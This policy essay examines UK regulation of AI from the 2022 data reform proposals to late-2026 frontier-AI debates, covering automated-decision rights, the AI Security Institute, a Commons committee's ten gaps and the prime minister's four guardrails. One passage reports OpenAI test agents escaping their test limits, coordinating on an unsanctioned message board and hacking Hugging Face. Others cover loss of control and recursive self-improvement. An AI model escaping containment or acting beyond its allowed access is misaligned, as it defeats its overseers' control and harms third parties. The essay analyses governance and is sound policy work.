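| When could the bank reject her request for her data? | If "manifestly unfounded or excessive" | If "vexatious or excessive" | If "manifestly unfounded or excessive" |

In July 2022, a bank that had used software to refuse a woman a loan would probably have argued that it needed an automated decision to enter into a contract with her. She could have replied that the bank had staff who could assess loans, so the software was convenient but not necessary. If she was right and had not consented, the bank had broken the law by leaving the decision to software, even if the refusal was sensible. If the bank was right, she could still have asked for a person to reconsider the refusal.

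Under the Bill, she could have objected to the decision itself but no longer to software making it.

Under the law in December 2026, she is in much the same position. The new rules apply to decisions made on or after 5 February 2026, and *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* preserve the old safeguards for earlier ones. The bank must also handle any complaint from her about its use of her data that it received on or after 19 June 2026. None of this entitles her to the loan, since an employee can review her application properly and refuse it again.

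Her position would be stronger if the software had used sensitive data, such as an illness she had mentioned to explain some missed payments. The bank could then leave the decision to software only if she had explicitly consented to its use of all the data behind the decision, or if it met a strict test of substantial public interest.

The change affects most borrowers less than either side suggested, because banks could often rely on the contract exception already. It matters more where an organisation has no contract with the people it assesses and has not asked for their consent, as when a company screens strangers for fraud. Such a company used to need specific legal authority to let software make a significant decision alone, but now it usually needs only to have a lawful reason for using the data and to provide the four safeguards.

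### What is in force

All of the Act's data protection provisions have been in force since 19 June 2026, according to Boys & Maughan's *ICO Updates Guidance on the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Those that matter most for AI took effect in stages:

- On 5 February 2026, the new rules on automated decisions and research began to apply. The regulator gained powers to summon people for interviews and to require organisations to commission reports.
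- On 19 June 2026, organisations became legally responsible for handling complaints about their use of personal data.
- On 30 September 2026, the Information Commission replaced the ICO.

Under separate rules, the police must also normally provide the four safeguards when software alone makes a decision that seriously harms someone's interests. They may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, as long as a person reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The test for the intelligence services is looser. Their decisions don't count as entirely automated if someone has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result, even if that person doesn't use it.

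With the approval of both Houses of Parliament, ministers can still change how the main rule works by making regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement and which decisions are significant. Latham & Watkins' *Data (Use and Access) Bill* quotes the official explanation for this power, which is that technology and society's expectations will change. Ministers can also add to the four safeguards in the Act but cannot remove any of them. The power over definitions is more worrying, because if ministers decided that a quick glance at a score was meaningful involvement, the borrower would lose all four safeguards.

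The regulator published its first guidance on the Act the day it became law, but its detailed guidance on automated decisions has taken longer. The ICO (2026) consulted on a draft from 31 March to 29 May. In it, the ICO describes the reform as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy, *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*). It counts decisions about access to credit among those that can be significant (Digital Policy Alert, *Information Commissioner's Office closes consultation on guidance on automated decision-making including profiling*), so the refused borrower should be covered. The law firm Wiggin, in *Automated Decision-Making*, took the draft's length as a sign that organisations still have a wide range of requirements to meet.

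The ICO planned to keep the previous guidance available until the new version was ready. A bank that automates its lending in December 2026 must follow the new law, but the ICO's guidance on how it interprets that law is still only a draft.

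## Rules for the most capable AI models

The 2022 Bill would have applied to a company that trained an AI model on personal data, but only to protect the data. Neither the Bill nor the AI paper that DCMS published the same day dealt with what the finished model could do. The paper left this out because DCMS thought AI's risks depended mainly on how people used it. General-purpose models, which can do many tasks and be built into many products, are the biggest problem for this approach. They can be dangerous before anyone has chosen a use for them, and no British regulator is responsible for the companies that develop them.

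### Risks that come before any use

In July 2026, several AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the limits of the test. They communicated through an unsanctioned message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, according to the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the Minister for AI from Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee. No customer had used the agents in any sector, so no sector's regulator could have set rules for them.

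British law barely covers such a case. Hacking is a crime, but the basic offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies only to a person who knows that the access is unauthorised, and OpenAI had not intended its agents to break in. The ICO might investigate if personal data had leaked. But no official had the power to check before the test that the agents were properly contained.

Models that never escape raise the same problem. A model that is good at finding flaws in software can help a bank repair its systems and a criminal attack them. The FCA can tell the bank how to manage the model, but the criminal will ignore its guidance. The developer decides whether the model refuses dangerous requests, who has access to it, and how to stop thieves from copying it. Those decisions affect every later use, but none of the regulators DCMS relied on supervises them.

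Regulating AI by sector leaves some uses of the most capable models uncovered. A supporter of the 2022 approach could rightly argue that a model causes harm only when someone uses it, but the user may be a criminal or the developer's own research team, and neither has a sector regulator. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, made a similar case to American policymakers. It wanted dedicated rules for the most capable models "on top of existing sector-specific regulation", because such models develop new abilities unpredictably and are hard to make reliably safe. Sector regulation would still be needed, since a supermarket could use even a carefully tested language model to reject job applicants unfairly.

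### What DCMS said about language models

In July 2022, DCMS mentioned three large language models: OpenAI's GPT-3, DeepMind's Chinchilla and Google's LaMDA. But its two examples, the text and image generator and the customer service start-up, were about people who use a model or build on one.

DCMS suggested no specific responsibilities for a model's developer. It did not discuss whether anyone should test a model before its release, or what to do about one that could help somebody make a weapon. The National AI Strategy of 2021 had said that the government took seriously the long-term risk of a very general AI whose goals did not match people's. But DCMS asked regulators to avoid controls on hypothetical risks, which in 2022 included this one.

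Omitting rules for the most capable models was easier to defend in 2022 than it is now. GPT-3 could write plausible text, but it could not work alone for hours or break into another company's computers. DCMS had also kept its principles out of statute so that the government could change its approach quickly if the technology changed.

### From a taskforce to a promised bill

The government changed course gradually. In its March 2023 white paper, it discussed foundation models but considered it premature to regulate them specifically. A month later, it announced £100 million for a taskforce to study them. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Before the summit, ministers encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies, as the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) explains.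 The summit's agenda covered the risks of misuse, loss of control and harm to society.

Twenty-eight countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley that recognised these risks, and several developers agreed that governments should be able to test their models before release. Neither the declaration nor the agreement was legally binding. Sunak also turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute.

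In its February 2024 response to the white paper consultation, the government accepted the main objection to its approach, that general-purpose systems did not fit neatly into any one regulator's remit and that regulating only by context might miss serious risks and leave developers unaccountable. It expected that countries would eventually want binding rules if AI kept improving and voluntary measures fell short. It suggested using a model's computing power and its results in capability tests to decide which developers the rules should cover.

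The government set demanding conditions for a law on the most capable AI models. It would legislate only if existing protections and legal powers were inadequate, ministers doubted that every relevant developer would act voluntarily, and they had found a targeted measure that worked. Each condition is reasonable, but together they made it likely that the government would legislate only after something had gone wrong, because little else would show that voluntary measures had failed.

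Labour went further in its manifesto for the July 2024 election, promising "binding regulation" of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for the parliamentary session, was vaguer. On 17 July 2024 the King said that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", but the list of bills did not include one on AI. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would legislate the following year to make developers' voluntary commitments binding and to give the institute more independence from ministers, but he never published a draft. In 2025 ministers considered a broader bill that would also cover copyright, then postponed it. By the end of that year Kyle's successor had almost ruled out a bill.

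### The AI Security Institute

The government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. It has more than 100 technical specialists, who test whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon, and try to get round the developer's safeguards. They also study how people might lose control of a model. If they find a fault early enough, the developer can fix it before release. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), the minister's statement to Parliament of 12 October 2026, says they were testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

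AISI is not a regulator, and it can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. A developer that agrees can still release the model before the tests are finished or disregard the results. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation also does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents.

The minister's statement contained a sign of this weakness. Narayan reported that the government had spent several weeks in talks with developers and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before their release. Some of the talks took place at a gathering the King hosted in Scotland, and others at the United Nations in New York. The talks succeeded, but an institute with a legal right of access would not have needed them. The US government's involvement also suggests that access depends on Washington as well as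 on the companies.

Relying on consent has advantages. A developer's engineers may speak more freely to scientists who cannot fine their employer, and a company under a legal duty may hand over only what the statute lists. But the government could still seek cooperation first and use a power to demand access only if a developer refused.

Even with such a power, AISI would fill only part of the gap. It focuses on serious security threats and does not check whether a language model ranks CVs fairly, so it would not help the supermarket's rejected applicants.

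### The minister's plans of 12 October

Narayan told Parliament that the country "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage AI's risks. He then announced several measures:

- The government would extend a programme that uses frontier AI to find weaknesses in its own computer systems. Two pilots had found and dealt with 1,352 vulnerabilities in 18 departments.
- Officials would plan how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm.
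- Ministers would consider strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, for instance so that organisations identify and report near misses.
- The government would explore how British expertise in computer hardware could help outsiders verify what developers claim about their systems.

Patrick Vallance chairs a taskforce that oversees the wider programme and reports to the prime minister.

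These measures would make Britain better at defending itself, but none of them requires anything of an AI developer. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill mainly covers organisations that an attacker might target. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it tightens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres and managed IT providers, and requires these organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Like DCMS's 2022 proposals, which took much the same approach, the bill regulates the places where AI could do damage. A water company needs good defences whoever built the model behind an attack, but those defences don't stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model.

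AISI was similarly cautious in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), also published on 12 October. It argued that progress had outpaced several risk management practices, and that risks were now emerging earlier, while companies were still developing their models. But it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. It hoped to work with them on best practice, which could later inform formal technical standards.

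In a speech that day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared the present with 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors. He said earlier laws to protect children in the mills had achieved little because the state could not enforce them, and argued that expertise and institutions matter as much as legislation. The precedent is awkward for his policy because AISI, unlike the 1833 inspectors, has no Act of Parliament to enforce.

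Narayan also promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that shortly before, at the Labour conference, Narayan had said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" because, he said, Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could surpass or escape human control. He claimed that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build one, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

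John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese's publication partner Tech Policy Press that this overstated the law. Developers may train models on their own or licensed material, and those who use unlicensed material are more likely to be sued by the copyright owner than prosecuted. A bigger flaw in the argument is that it concerns only training in Britain. Getty Images dropped the training claim from its London lawsuit against the developer Stability AI because it had no evidence that the training had happened in the UK. A ban on building superintelligence in Britain would do little to protect people from one built in California.

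### Ten gaps

The day after Narayan's statement, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened an inquiry into AI safety. They first heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then put that evidence directly to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). AISI and senior officials appeared last. The committee agreed its first report, *Guardrails for growth*, four weeks later and published it on 18 November. Seven of the committee's 11 members belonged to the governing party.

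The title reverses the reasoning of 2022, when DCMS feared that rules would hold back growth. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued that Britain would not adopt AI widely unless people trusted it, and that recent incidents had damaged that trust. Using OECD estimates, the committee calculated that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to economic output. The figure estimates what AI might contribute in good conditions, but not how much of the gain depends on trust or how far regulation would increase it.

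The committee identified ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so it matters how many of these gaps Parliament could close without help from other countries. The assessment of this in the right-hand column is not the committee's.

| Gap | What a UK law could do alone |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risks | Set limits for models on sale in the UK |
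| No legal power to obtain access to models | Make access a condition of sale |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Require it of developers that sell or work in the UK |
| Weak controls on training, containment and developers' internal use | Little, except at laboratories in the UK |
| No evidence of safety before release | Make it a condition of sale |
| No compulsory reporting of incidents | Require it of developers that sell or work in the UK |
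| No power to restrict or halt a model | Stop companies from offering it in the UK |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Little, if the developer publishes the model abroad |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Let people sue in UK courts, though collecting damages abroad may be hard |
| Too little protection for whistleblowers | Protect people who work in the UK |

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy the model and run it on their own computers, and the developer cannot recall it. The committee was particularly concerned about Chinese developers, which increasingly publish their weights. Their models are cheap and easy to adopt, so they could become part of many British products without any agreement between the developers and the government.

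The committee thought no single measure would be enough, and that five might be needed together: targeted laws against known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It asked the government for a strategy that explained how existing and new laws would fit together.

The duty to prevent harm would be the biggest change. Under the 2022 approach, a regulator had to find that someone had broken the rules of a particular field. A general duty would require developers to consider what could go wrong before anyone used their models. British employers have had a comparable duty since the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which requires them to protect their workers as far as is reasonably practicable and leaves much of the detail to guidance. Such a duty does not go out of date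 when the technology changes. It would be harder to apply to AI, though, because a developer knows much less about how millions of people will use its model than an employer knows about its own factory.

### The letter and the four guardrails

Eleven days after the committee's report, AISI's directors gave the prime minister a more urgent warning. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. The companies might eventually reach recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. The directors believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they wrote that they "remain highly uncertain" about this.

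They had firmer grounds for their view of safety methods. According to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), they wrote that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend, and that no reliable evidence shows current techniques will work on more capable systems. They also reported that OpenAI had valued its research agents' work in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares. The comparison shows how heavily OpenAI relies on AI in its research, but not how much faster the research is going.

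*AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), explains that experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are and how to prevent them. But the letter matters even to sceptics because it came from the government's own specialists, who have tested more of these models than anyone else in the British state.

Burnham quoted from it on 30 November at the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of the Commons select committees question the prime minister. Three days earlier, a cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. In the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), Burnham said the attack's speed and nature indicated that the attackers had used AI tools, but there was no evidence so far that they had taken personal data. He added that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the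 previous six months combined. Part of that increase may reflect better detection, since victims can report AI's involvement only if they recognise it.

He proposed four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office published the same day:

- AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers should be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
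- Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. Burnham suggested that some of these experts might work inside the companies.
- AI should be a force for good, built for purposes such as science and medicine and kept from people who would misuse it.

The UK takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, for 2027. Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on these guardrails by their summit that November. AISI is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. According to Chris Elmore, a Foreign Office minister, the government will announce its full priorities for the presidency after that meeting. Burnham also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The Budget had provided another £500 million for work that includes testing frontier AI and protecting schools, hospitals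 and councils.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, welcomed the guardrails as close to the committee's own recommendations, but asked whether developers would accept them. He said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript, records the prime minister's reply that he had spoken to the leading companies, and that even people there were worried and thought intervention was necessary. That is encouraging, but a company that supports transparency in general can still withhold a particular document, and the guardrails give nobody the power to obtain it.

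### International agreement or a bill

When the Liaison Committee asked about an AI bill, Burnham indicated that countries should agree common principles before Britain legislated further, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He accepted that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill did not fully deal with the problem, but set no timetable for other measures.

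The government's best argument is that the models cross borders. Narayan said in his October speech that openly distributed models "make it impossible to be an isolated island". The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee agreed that most leading developers were beyond the UK's jurisdiction. If a Chinese company publishes a dangerous model, a British Act will not stop people from downloading it elsewhere and using it against British targets. Nor will it stop an American laboratory from letting AI improve itself without supervision. Only an agreement that includes the US and China could deal with those risks.

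But this argument does not cover most of the ten gaps. Britain already requires foreign makers of medicines and medical devices to meet its rules before selling there. The EU has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and American companies still sell their models in Europe. Google DeepMind, a leading developer, is based in London, so Parliament could directly regulate its laboratories and protect its whistleblowers.

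The risk is that a company would delay its products in Britain or keep them out altogether. This threat is more credible in the UK than in the EU because the UK is a much smaller market. Ministers could reduce this risk by asking for information that developers already have to prepare for the EU.

Timing is another reason not to wait. The summit is almost a year away, and Burnham himself acknowledged that the world could not wait for it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A compact would not be enough either, because an international agreement does not bind companies in the UK until Parliament puts it into law. A government that began drafting a bill only after the summit would probably not have an Act in force before 2028 or 2029.

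An agreement to put into law is far from certain. On 22 September, Burnham told the UN General Assembly that Britain could be an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards. Hours earlier, President Trump had told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in superintelligence, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. The G20 works by consensus, so one reluctant member can block or weaken a text. In February 2025, Britain itself joined the US in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which China had signed. The US and China have both agreed to a British text before, the Bletchley declaration, but it required nothing of them.

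A law passed now might have to change once countries agreed on standards, and companies could face two sets of rules in the meantime. That is a good reason to wait before defining acceptable risk or the proof of safety in detail, but not to delay a duty to report serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers or a legal right for AISI to test models. Any serious agreement would need something similar to these. Two of these three measures would put into law what Burnham has asked of developers in his guardrails.

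Ministers and the committee disagree less than their statements suggest. Both want an international convention, and the committee has called for evidence on how Britain could use its G20 presidency to secure one. They disagree mainly about whether to pass a domestic law first, and the committee has the better case for doing so. A short Act would give British negotiators a working example to offer other countries, and would still be useful if the negotiations failed.

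### What survives of the 2022 approach

Existing regulators still oversee how organisations use AI. The government confirmed this on 20 November in its reply to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, and Business Quarter reports that ministers emphasised the continuing role of specialist regulators. The supermarket, the bank and the manufacturer of the tumour classifier therefore answer to the same regulators as in 2022, under much the same laws.

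The government no longer thinks it is enough to regulate AI according to the context in which it is used. Three of Burnham's four guardrails cover how developers build, test and control their models, regardless of how customers later use them. DCMS had wanted regulators to leave hypothetical risks alone, but ministers now plan for recursive self-improvement on the advice of experts who say they are highly uncertain. The work has also moved to the centre of government. DCMS had expected to rely on the regulators, but there is now a Cabinet committee, a taskforce and a national testing institute.

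The reluctance to legislate has lasted longest. Like the six principles of 2022, the four guardrails have no legal force, and the government is again asking for cooperation first. In 2022 it asked British regulators, public bodies that generally do what ministers reasonably request, but now it is asking a few very large companies, most of them foreign, that are competing to build the most capable model.
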